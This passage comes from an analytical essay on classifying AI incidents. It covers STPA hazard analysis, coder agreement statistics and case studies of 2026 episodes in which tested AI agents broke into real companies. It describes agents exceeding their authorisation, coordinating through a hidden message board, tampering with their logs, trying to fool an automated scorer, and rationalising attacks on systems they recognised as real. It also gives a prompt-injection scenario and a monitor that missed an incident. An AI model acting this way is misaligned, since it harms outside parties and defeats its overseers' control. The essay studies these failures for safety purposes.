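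- no international standard covered such databases.

Each of these fully explains the step, so the choice between them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash. Labelling it "pilot error" would also leave the misleading chart in use. Leveson adds that investigators looking for someone to blame often stop working backwards once they find that person.

### Safety as a matter of control

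Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It is built on safety constraints, which are conditions a system must always meet, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Valves, operators, managers and regulators can all help enforce a constraint. In STAMP, an accident means the controls did not enforce the constraints, whether because a part broke, a design was wrong or a manager ignored a warning.

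A controller, human or automatic, acts on a "process model", which is its picture of the thing it controls. Feedback keeps this picture up to date. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer's process model recorded the craft as landed, and the computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air.

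Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, uses STAMP to explain a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. As pressure rose during a restart, a safety device closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out. The device worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas. The operators kept heating the reactor because they thought it was starting too slowly, and everyone believed that the liquid inside could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators had no training in starting up the plant, and government inspectors mainly checked that Shell had the right documents.

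A narrow investigation could blame the operators for an accident. Leveson expects more benefit from correcting systemic causes than from any other fix, because causes such as poor control over changes contribute to many different accidents. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* gives this some support, reporting that accidents in different industries have similar causes even though the scenarios differ.

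### A small hazard analysis for an AI agent

STAMP also has a method for finding dangers in advance, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Leveson and Thomas describe it in their *STPA Handbook*.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to send patients' records to outside specialists. The agent can read the hospital's files, search the web and upload documents. A gateway between the hospital's network and the internet blocks uploads to any address not on an approved list. An analysis would have four steps.

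1. Identify the losses and hazards. The losses are the outcomes that the hospital and its patients want to avoid, such as the exposure of private information or a delay in treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard here is that a record goes to someone who has no right to it. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, which is that records must go only to authorised recipients.
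2. Draw the control structure. Managers set the policy, IT staff maintain the approved list and can disconnect the agent, the gateway filters uploads, and the agent sends records. Logs, alerts and receipts provide feedback.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. For each action, the analysts ask whether it could cause a hazard if it is missing, if it is taken, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
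4. Write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

The third step might produce these entries for two of the actions.

| Control action | Missing | Taken | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uploads a record | The specialist has no record to work from | A stranger receives the record | The record goes before the patient consents | The upload stops early and leaves out a scan |
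| IT staff disconnect the agent | A leak continues | Urgent referrals stop although nothing has leaked | The records have already gone | The agent stays offline long after the repair |

The fourth step might produce three scenarios for the case where a stranger receives the record.

| Causal scenario | Category | Does the gateway stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hides text in a web page that gives a false new address for the specialist | Misuse | Yes |
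| The specialist's website is down, and the agent, whose training rewarded finished tasks, knowingly breaks a rule by using a public file-sharing site | Misalignment | Yes |
| IT staff mistype an address on the approved list, and the agent has no way of knowing | Accident | No |

The analysts can complete the first three steps without asking what anybody intended. Intent first appears in the causal scenarios, and even there the remedies don't correspond to misuse, misalignment and accident. The gateway works against both the attacker and the misaligned agent but misses the typing error. To catch that, the hospital could have each new recipient confirm a test message before any real record goes out.

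Other remedies do depend on the category. Training the agent to ignore instructions in web pages would help against the attacker, but not when the agent breaks a rule to finish its task. The example therefore shows that one safeguard can cover several categories, not that all do. It also shows that a latent condition can matter more than any category. If doctors complained about delays and the IT staff set the gateway to warn instead of block, both the attacker and the misaligned agent would succeed.

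### Safety and security in one analysis

Engineers have traditionally handled safety and security in separate teams. Leveson and William Young combined the two in STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA. Its early steps are the same as in a safety analysis, and analysts consider deliberate acts only when they write the causal scenarios.

The argument for analysing the system first is that defenders can change it but often know little about who might attack it or why. A missile crew may fire on a friendly aircraft because a signal was lost or because an enemy faked one. In both cases, the crew mistakes the aircraft for a hostile one, and better ways to identify aircraft could prevent both errors.

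Leveson (2026) writes that STPA itself does not distinguish intentional causes from unintentional ones. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, avoids the word "accident" because he wants the analysis to cover deliberate misuse. *SAFE and Secure* presents another method that combines safety and security analysis, in which analysts separate the immediate effect of an error from its cause.

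*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. Its list of hazards includes an unlogged call to the model, results attributed to the wrong model version, and a system description tampered with to steer the analysis. Only the tampering requires malicious intent, but STPA derives a safety constraint from each hazard in the same way.

STPA-Sec may suit some AI systems better than others. *Data flow based extension of the system theoretic process analysis* reports limitations in applying it to systems organised around flows of data, and proposes an extension to address them.

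### What system analysis adds to AI cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe find that the causes of real accidents often lay outside the AI system. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers had been able to review safety drivers' behaviour after their drives, but had rarely done so.

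According to Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), US investigators identified the driver's role as the probable cause of the Uber crash and listed the company's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe therefore overstate the finding when they report that investigators declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. The case still supports the system approach, since oversight was a layer of defence that could have caught a distracted driver.

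Dobbe discusses a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in the same way. The car's Autopilot could not recognise a lorry crossing its path, and its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, a form of over-reliance that human-factors research calls "misuse". Besides improving the vision system, Dobbe suggests constraining the car to use it only where its errors could not cause danger. This would protect drivers even before the system became reliable.

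Dobbe's most telling case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the process model should have included what a false accusation would do to a family. The designers would then have seen the need for a proper way to contest accusations. Asking who intended the harm would not have pointed to this remedy. Dobbe renewed his criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

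Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that helps researchers inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. In one scenario, a bug affects the function that should erase the agent's memory between tasks. In another, the agent persuades a human checker to approve something harmful. In a third, staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants its research finished and staff lack the authority to insist. Krueger complained that the split between accident and misuse left no place for this kind of commercial pressure. With STPA, Mylius can record both the pressure and the bug as causes of unsafe control actions.

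Mylius complains that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. He does not claim that only STPA could find these causes.

### An attacker adapts and a fault does not

Critics can fairly object that a method developed for accidents may underestimate an opponent. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that Reason's model emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action. The one-in-a-million figure for the hospital's three checks does not hold for a forger who can keep trying.

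STPA is less vulnerable to this objection because it considers worst-case conditions instead of multiplying probabilities. But the worst case depends on who or what is behind the unsafe action. An attacker or a misaligned agent blocked by the gateway might disguise the records or trick the IT staff into approving a new address, but a mistyped address would lead to neither. Mylius's scenario of the persuaded checker also has no obvious equivalent among ordinary faults. Analysts can leave intent until late in the analysis, but they have to consider it to decide how clever an opponent the gateway must withstand.

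### Whether the analysis is worth its cost

Mylius's demonstration covers one agent in one company, yet it has 18 hazards and at least 24 control actions. An analyst who asks four questions about each action has at least 96 to answer before writing any causal scenarios. Mylius worked through only four unsafe actions in detail.

He replies that companies can start with the losses they fear most and reuse much of the work. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He also suggests that language models could do part of the work, although *Who Analyses the Analyser?* shows that such tools introduce new hazards.

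Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA and HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a problem with a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Older methods can therefore also take a lot of work and still miss hazards. The comparison is encouraging for STPA, but it covers only one plant, and the account comes from STPA's inventor.

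### Whether anyone remains accountable

If every accident has causes throughout an organisation, individuals may escape responsibility. Dobbe presents "Blame is the enemy of safety" as one of Leveson's lessons, and a negligent company might welcome it as a way to avoid blame.

Reason replies that people will not report errors if they expect to be punished for every one. He cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless. He does not want to excuse the rest, and recommends a "just culture", in which everyone understands which acts are blameless and which are blameworthy. He also points out that blaming an individual suits managers, because it separates the act from the institution's responsibility. A label such as "operator error" can therefore protect powerful people, just as a vague reference to "the system" can.

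Leveson assigns responsibility, authority and accountability to each controller, which makes it harder for a company to say afterwards that nobody was responsible for a danger. But the analysis depends on where analysts draw the system's boundary and whose losses they count. Dobbe warns that system-safety methods always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and wants vulnerable people to have a say in the design. In Mylius's demonstration, all six listed losses fall on the AI company, although he notes that a full analysis could include other parties.

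In the case of the pharmacy assistant that approved forged prescriptions, a control diagram would show the testers' warning as feedback that reached managers who could have stopped the launch. It would therefore include what the schemes for classifying the case most often leave out. A court would still have to ask what the managers knew to decide whether they were negligent or reckless.

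## Whether independent classifiers assign the same category

The fourth of the five tests is whether people working independently put the same incident in the same category. Two people could read the same file on the pharmacy case and disagree about what the managers knew, or about whether the assistant's notes show that it recognised the forgeries. If such disagreements are common, a statement such as "a third of AI incidents are misuse" depends as much on who classified the incidents as on the incidents themselves. Only a trial in which several people classify the same incidents separately can show how often they disagree.

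### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders each sort 100 AI incidents into misuse, misalignment and accident, and choose the same category for 70 of them. That sounds respectable, but they would have agreed on some incidents even if they had picked labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

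Suppose two coders each label 50 of 100 incidents as misuse, 30 as misalignment and 20 as accident, and they agree on 70 of them. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose misuse for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of incidents, misalignment for 9% and accident for 4%, so they would agree on 38% by chance. Kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, is (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.52.

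Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of coders. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

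Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If both coders had labelled 80 incidents misuse, 10 misalignment and 10 accident, chance agreement would be 66%, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.12.

A single figure also doesn't show where the coders disagreed. The invented table below shows one way the two coders could have reached a kappa of 0.52.

| | Second coder: misuse | Second coder: misalignment | Second coder: accident |
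|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: misuse | 42 | 7 | 1 |
| First coder: misalignment | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| First coder: accident | 1 | 7 | 12 |

When coders judge whether each category applies, yes or no, kappa is 0.68 for misuse, 0.50 for accident and 0.33 for misalignment. These coders could give a tolerable estimate of how much misuse there is, but their estimate of misalignment would be unreliable.

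### Three views of HFACS

Researchers have tested HFACS, the four-level scheme from aviation, more often than most systems of its kind, and they disagree about the results. In *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2015), Cohen and the scheme's developers, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement between coders. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and more cases, and when they used the scheme in its original form.

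Agreement was much lower in a trial in military air traffic control. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011), four controllers and three human-factors specialists trained from a workbook and then coded findings from 14 incident reports. The controllers agreed on the category about 36% of the time and the specialists about 35%, so expertise in human factors didn't improve agreement.

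Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, accused the 2015 review of misrepresenting three studies of the version of HFACS used by the US Department of Defense. He argued that overall agreement in those studies looked acceptable mainly because coders agreed about which codes obviously did not apply. By his count, five of the six studies designed to test whether HFACS was reliable had found that it was not.

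Simple arithmetic supports this objection. The Defense Department's version had 147 fine-grained codes. If two investigators each choose five codes for a crash and have none in common, they still agree about the 137 codes that neither chose. Their agreement would be 93%, but their kappa would be slightly below zero. *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense...* (O'Connor, 2008) reports this pattern among 123 naval aviators, who agreed on the codes that did not apply but not on those that did.

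In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell said that the fine-grained codes are not part of HFACS and that reducing their number would be more prudent than discarding the framework. By then the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground mishaps because it considered the results unreliable.

The most favourable test suggests that Shappell is right about the number of codes. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals who had just completed a two-day HFACS course. Each classified 95 short statements about causes, taken from real accident reports and selected for clarity. Alpha was 0.79 for the four broad levels but 0.67 for the 19 categories. When 59 of the participants repeated the exercise two weeks later, they chose the same category for only about 78% of the statements,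 which limits how much agreement can be expected between different people.

The participants in Ergai and colleagues' study often disagreed about which kind of error a statement described, and alpha for "decision errors" was just 0.46. But they rarely confused errors with violations, the deliberate breaking of rules. For each of the ten statements that they mostly classed as operators' violations, fewer than 10% of participants chose any type of error. Any scheme based on intent requires coders to separate deliberate acts from errors, and these results show that trained people can do so reasonably well when a single sentence describes the act. Coders with a full incident report have to find the relevant acts first, which probably gives them more opportunity to disagree.

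Analysts can also disagree when they analyse the whole system. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), safety practitioners analysed the fatal Uber crash of 2018 with three methods, including one based on Leveson's STAMP. The researchers supplied the contributing factors, so the participants only had to place and connect or classify them. Among ten practitioners compared with one another, the median share of one person's choices that another person matched ranged from 27% to 61%, depending on the method and the step, below the study's threshold of 80%. The STAMP-based method did best overall, but if an organisation drops categories because its staff disagree about them, the staff may also disagree about control diagrams.

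### Judging intent after a death

The closest established scheme based on intent is the "manner of death", which medical examiners and coroners record on American death certificates as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. To distinguish a suicide from an accident, they must judge what the person intended, usually without being able to question them.

Goodin and Hanzlick (1997), in *Mind your manners. Part II*, gave 198 physicians 23 typical but often controversial scenarios. At least 80% chose the same manner of death in 11 scenarios, and all agreed in only one. Certification in forensic pathology made no difference. Few of the physicians had formal training in certifying deaths, and they did not widely recognise any textbook or person as an authority on the subject.

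The scenarios were difficult, so these results are weak evidence about routine deaths. But the physicians all read the same facts, so missing evidence cannot explain why their answers differed. They must have applied different standards, either for what counts as a suicide or an accident, or for how much evidence each label needs. Common rules could reduce such differences.

Medical examiners later produced written guidance. In *A Guide For Manner of Death Classification*, Hanzlick, Hunsaker and Davis (2002) tell examiners who change their approach that they need not amend old certificates, but may then have to explain why they classified deaths in similar or identical circumstances differently. Anyone who compares figures from before and after such a change could mistake its effect for a change in how people died.

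AI statistics are vulnerable to the same problem. If a database switched from the 2016 definition of an accident to Google DeepMind's, misalignment would appear to rise sharply even though the systems had not changed.

A medical examiner who cannot tell whether a drowning was suicide can write "undetermined" on the death certificate. The three AI risk categories have no such option, so a coder who cannot tell whether an incident was misuse, misalignment or accident must guess, and two coders' guesses will often differ.

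### What coders of AI incidents agree on

No published study appears to have had independent coders sort the same AI incidents into misuse, misalignment and accident. The available studies measure agreement on other features of incidents, and coders generally agree most on features stated outright in the incident report.

For *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two researchers sorted cases by topic, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Their agreement, measured by alpha, averaged 0.94. It fell to 0.43 for recruitment because one coder put AI systems that dismiss employees under "recruitment" and the other put them under "supervision". One more rule would resolve this disagreement. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers also agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, when they used a rulebook to assign outages of AI services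 to four types of technical cause, such as infrastructure or configuration failures.

Agreement was lower when coders had to decide how a harm came about. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and checked agreement on 150 of them. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the "failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved. They treat all findings that depend on failure modes as provisional. One of the hardest distinctions was between improper and malicious use, which is close to the boundary between accident and misuse.

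Jiao and colleagues allowed one failure mode per incident and recorded the cause closest to the harm. In one case, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure, although they noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Even with a rule for choosing the cause, agreement only just reached the level considered sufficient for tentative conclusions.

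*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) comes nearer to the three categories. Two of its authors recorded whether the most direct source of each harm was human or technical, and whether the harm was intentional. They trained on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and met periodically to resolve every disagreement. This is a sensible way to build a dataset, but their consensus doesn't show that another pair would reach the same answers from the same written instructions.

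Some disagreement comes from overlap between the categories, and more training for coders would not remove it. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o sort the risks in the MIT Repository into its seven domains. The model matched the human coders' labels 83% of the time. The largest group of mismatches involved risks that the model assigned to "malicious actors and misuse". One was the risk that people use an ideal system for a purpose its creators did not intend, which the human coders had put under system failures and limitations. Rao and colleagues say such mismatches are not necessarily errors, because the domains overlap.

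Newer language models can code incidents quickly and, for some labels, very consistently. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 9,001 incidents and give a supporting quotation for every label. On a sample of 100, its kappa with a human coder was 0.92 across all labels. A smaller Claude model independently coded a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system.

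Deciding who deployed a system can determine who counts as responsible. When hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, the AI Incident Database listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues do not use the database's deployer labels, and they exclude people who use a system privately. Their own labels do not include intent, so the kappa of 0.92 cannot show that a model would identify misuse reliably. Two models from one developer may also misread a report in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated coders.

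| Study | What the coders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* | Topic | Alpha 0.94 on average |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Technical cause of an outage | Kappa 0.89 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Type of risk (two models) | Kappa 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | Alpha 0.67 |

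The rows are not strictly comparable, since the coders, cases and number of categories differ, but they suggest what a test of the three categories might find. Coders would probably agree most on flagrant misuse, because a scammer's actions often make the purpose obvious. They would probably agree least on whether a case is misalignment or an accident, which under Shah and colleagues' definitions depends on what the model "knew". News reports seldom contain that information, and even a developer with its own records can revise its diagnosis, as Anthropic did after its models broke into outside systems in 2026.

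### When coders know how the event ended

People who classify an incident nearly always know that it ended badly, and this affects how they judge the conduct that led to it. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anaesthetists assessed the care in 21 cases where a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

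The anaesthetists were judging whether colleagues had met a professional standard, which is close to judging negligence. Judgements of intent can shift too. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe described two versions of a story in which a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he does not care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of respondents said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally.

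This could affect the cases that already fit the AI categories badly. A developer who releases a system despite a known side effect resembles Knobe's chairman, so coders may be more likely to see intent if people died than if someone stopped the system in time. Assuming the worst could add to the effect. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* did this when a report did not establish whether anyone was harmed. For example, it assumed that a user had been wrong to put down a dog after a chatbot persuaded them to. That is reasonable for recording possible harm, but coders who then judge intent or care with the imagined outcome in mind may be harsher than the facts justify.

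### A study that would settle the matter

A convincing test would use a random sample of incidents from existing databases, because authors pick textbook examples for their clarity. The sample would also need to be fairly large. With 100 incidents, the kappa of 0.52 in the worked example has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.66, which spans fair to substantial agreement. With 400, the interval narrows to about 0.44 to 0.59.

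At least three people should code each incident. They should come from different fields, such as AI safety, computer security, law and accident investigation, because colleagues from one laboratory may share habits that aren't in their written definitions. Half the coders could choose a category directly. The others could answer the three yes/no questions about the developer, the user and the model, and a fixed rule would turn their answers into a category. Everyone should be able to answer "cannot tell" or "more than one".

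The most informative comparison would give some coders only the press reports and others the system's logs and written reasoning as well. If agreement rose sharply with the logs, the main problem would be missing information, and better incident reporting could solve much of it. If informed coders still disagreed, the definitions would more likely be at fault. The researchers could also give some coders a version of the incident in which somebody prevented the harm, to measure how much the outcome affects their choice of category.

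After a first round, the researchers should revise the instructions and test them on new incidents. Better instructions can improve agreement, but not necessarily on every category. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, a study of surgical deaths, overall kappa rose from 0.64 in the first pilot to 0.69 in the second, which covered 430 additional deaths. Agreement improved on leadership and communication, but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on situational awareness (whether the surgeons understood what was happening).

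Coders could agree and still be wrong, so the sample should include some staged incidents whose cause the researchers know. The researchers could hide an attacker's instruction in a web page, train a model with a faulty reward, or withhold a fact that the model needed, and then see which category the coders choose.

If alpha exceeded 0.80 for all three categories, and the coders classified most of the staged cases correctly, databases could publish shares of misuse, misalignment and accident with some confidence. If only misuse reached that level, they could report misuse separately and leave the other incidents unsorted until investigators had seen the logs. If alpha were below 0.67 among coders who had seen the logs, the definitions would need rewriting before anyone used them to count incidents.

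## The 2026 break-ins by AI models under test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, each reported that AI models had attacked real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. All three were measuring how well the models could hack, so they ran them without some of the safeguards in the public versions. None of the organisations meant to harm anyone outside the test.

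The investigators had the models' logs and written reasoning, and some investigators could rerun the models. If these cases can't be sorted into misuse, misalignment and accident even with this evidence, better records are unlikely to make the categories work for other cases.

### How the Hugging Face incident came about

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of some of its servers and downloaded private code and data. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and offline on one task from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the causes to the spring.

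Some tasks had no solution that the agents could reach. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files but had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked one of the few tools it could use, a server that supplied software packages. ExploitGym created the same problem on a larger scale. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

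The package server also undermined the agents' isolation. All the agents used the same login, so one could leave a file where others would find it. On 12 May an agent left a note asking for a file it needed. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, so they could exchange messages without having to break in. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

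OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it, so they replaced it and removed the shared login. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

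Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original, and the scoring system rewarded the copy. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that such probing had become more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the attack. OpenAI had also trained that model to be highly persistent, and the longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board.

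### What the agents wrote about the attack

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face.

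Many agents wrote that the attack lay outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher on the grounds that it was social engineering. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

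Under Shah and colleagues' definition this is misalignment, and it closely resembles the violations that Reason described. The agents wrote down that nobody had authorised the attack and then went ahead.

Yet the attack also rested on a factual error. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret answers that ExploitGym asks for. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read the published paper on the test and expected an automated scorer to check how each agent had obtained its answer. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Had they known there was no check, they could have cheated without breaking into anything. Their willingness to cheat was misaligned, but a mistaken belief led them to attack Hugging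 Face.

The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, whereas METR thinks they were mainly looking for information about the scorer. METR had a language model review 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work, and it judged the scorer the main motive for about 60%. The investigators did not have time to check these judgements closely, and the motives often overlapped. METR's account fits the messages better, since many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no solution.

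Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, and those that METR noticed were small tests. The agents' reasoning about the tampering concerned the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive humans. The clearest exceptions were a few harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files at Hugging Face. These findings may be unreliable because the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model deliberately misled them, but could not rule it out.

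### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The scenario seems less unusual than "outlier" implies, since more than a fifth of the tasks in the test had no known solution and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The explanation is also odd as an account of misalignment, because only persistence is clearly a property of the model. The impossible tasks were a fault in the test, and the messages depended on a server that OpenAI had provided.

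OpenAI's remedies cover much more than the model. It is isolating its research systems more strictly, monitoring models' written reasoning during training and tests, changing how it trains them, and reorganising how it responds to incidents. It says the reorganisation is necessary because the conduct of agents does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Its incident plan will include a procedure for misalignment, with rules on who may stop a test. Such a procedure might have helped on 27 June, when the staff on call knew about the message board and let the test continue.

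The incident also has some features of structural risk. One agent started the main message board, but agents had set up another about five hours earlier, and others before that. So restraint by any single agent would probably have made little difference, which is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk. But OpenAI had authority over all the agents and could have switched them off together. Calling the harm structural also tends to suggest that no one organisation could have prevented it, which would be untrue here.

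### Anthropic's first diagnosis

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents from 141,006 test runs. In each, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests.

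- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. It did this in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company that had no connection with the test. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

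Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but added that there is no perfectly sharp line between the two. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) It reasoned that the models had believed a false statement in their instructions, "arguably reasonably", and so mistook real systems for part of a simulation. On this view the incidents were accidents, like the joke about death that reached a user at a funeral.

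The same post contained evidence against that view. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the company was real, and then continued. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It later reasoned that this was not a problem, partly because it took a system date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged.

### What changed the diagnosis

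Anthropic blamed the break-ins on a failure of operational security and two alignment problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August. In its September assessment, it dropped the earlier qualification and described the models' conduct as misaligned. It called the two problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model pursues its task even when this could cause harm. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

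The facts of the first three incidents had not changed, but Anthropic now had a set of experiments, the most informative of which concerned Mythos 5.

- Investigators showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's own reasoning had clearly done so after only about 1% of its actions.
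- They paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the software, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88% of the time. By the time it published, that figure was close to zero.
- They told the model that nobody running the test would read its answer. It then acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise.
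- They added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed itself to the plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that this might be so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way.

The model still published by its original route unless it was told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

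The last experiment in the list is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. If a false belief had caused the conduct, weakening the belief should have reduced the conduct, but it didn't. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

Shah and colleagues' definition handles this case fairly well because it does not depend on what the system says about itself. Copies of Mythos 5 could tell from most of the results that the systems were real, so the information was available to them, unlike in the funeral example. By this definition the conduct was already misaligned in July, but Anthropic lacked the evidence to show it.

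But the definition was of little use to anyone without access to the model. A careful reader of the July post could reasonably have recorded an accident, and that entry might remain uncorrected in a database. The same account can also mislead automated classifiers. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

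### Four models, several failures

The September label also covers conduct that differed a good deal between models. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but thought it was a permitted target. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Its main failing was that it never checked whether the target was permitted, which in a person would look more like carelessness than self-deception.

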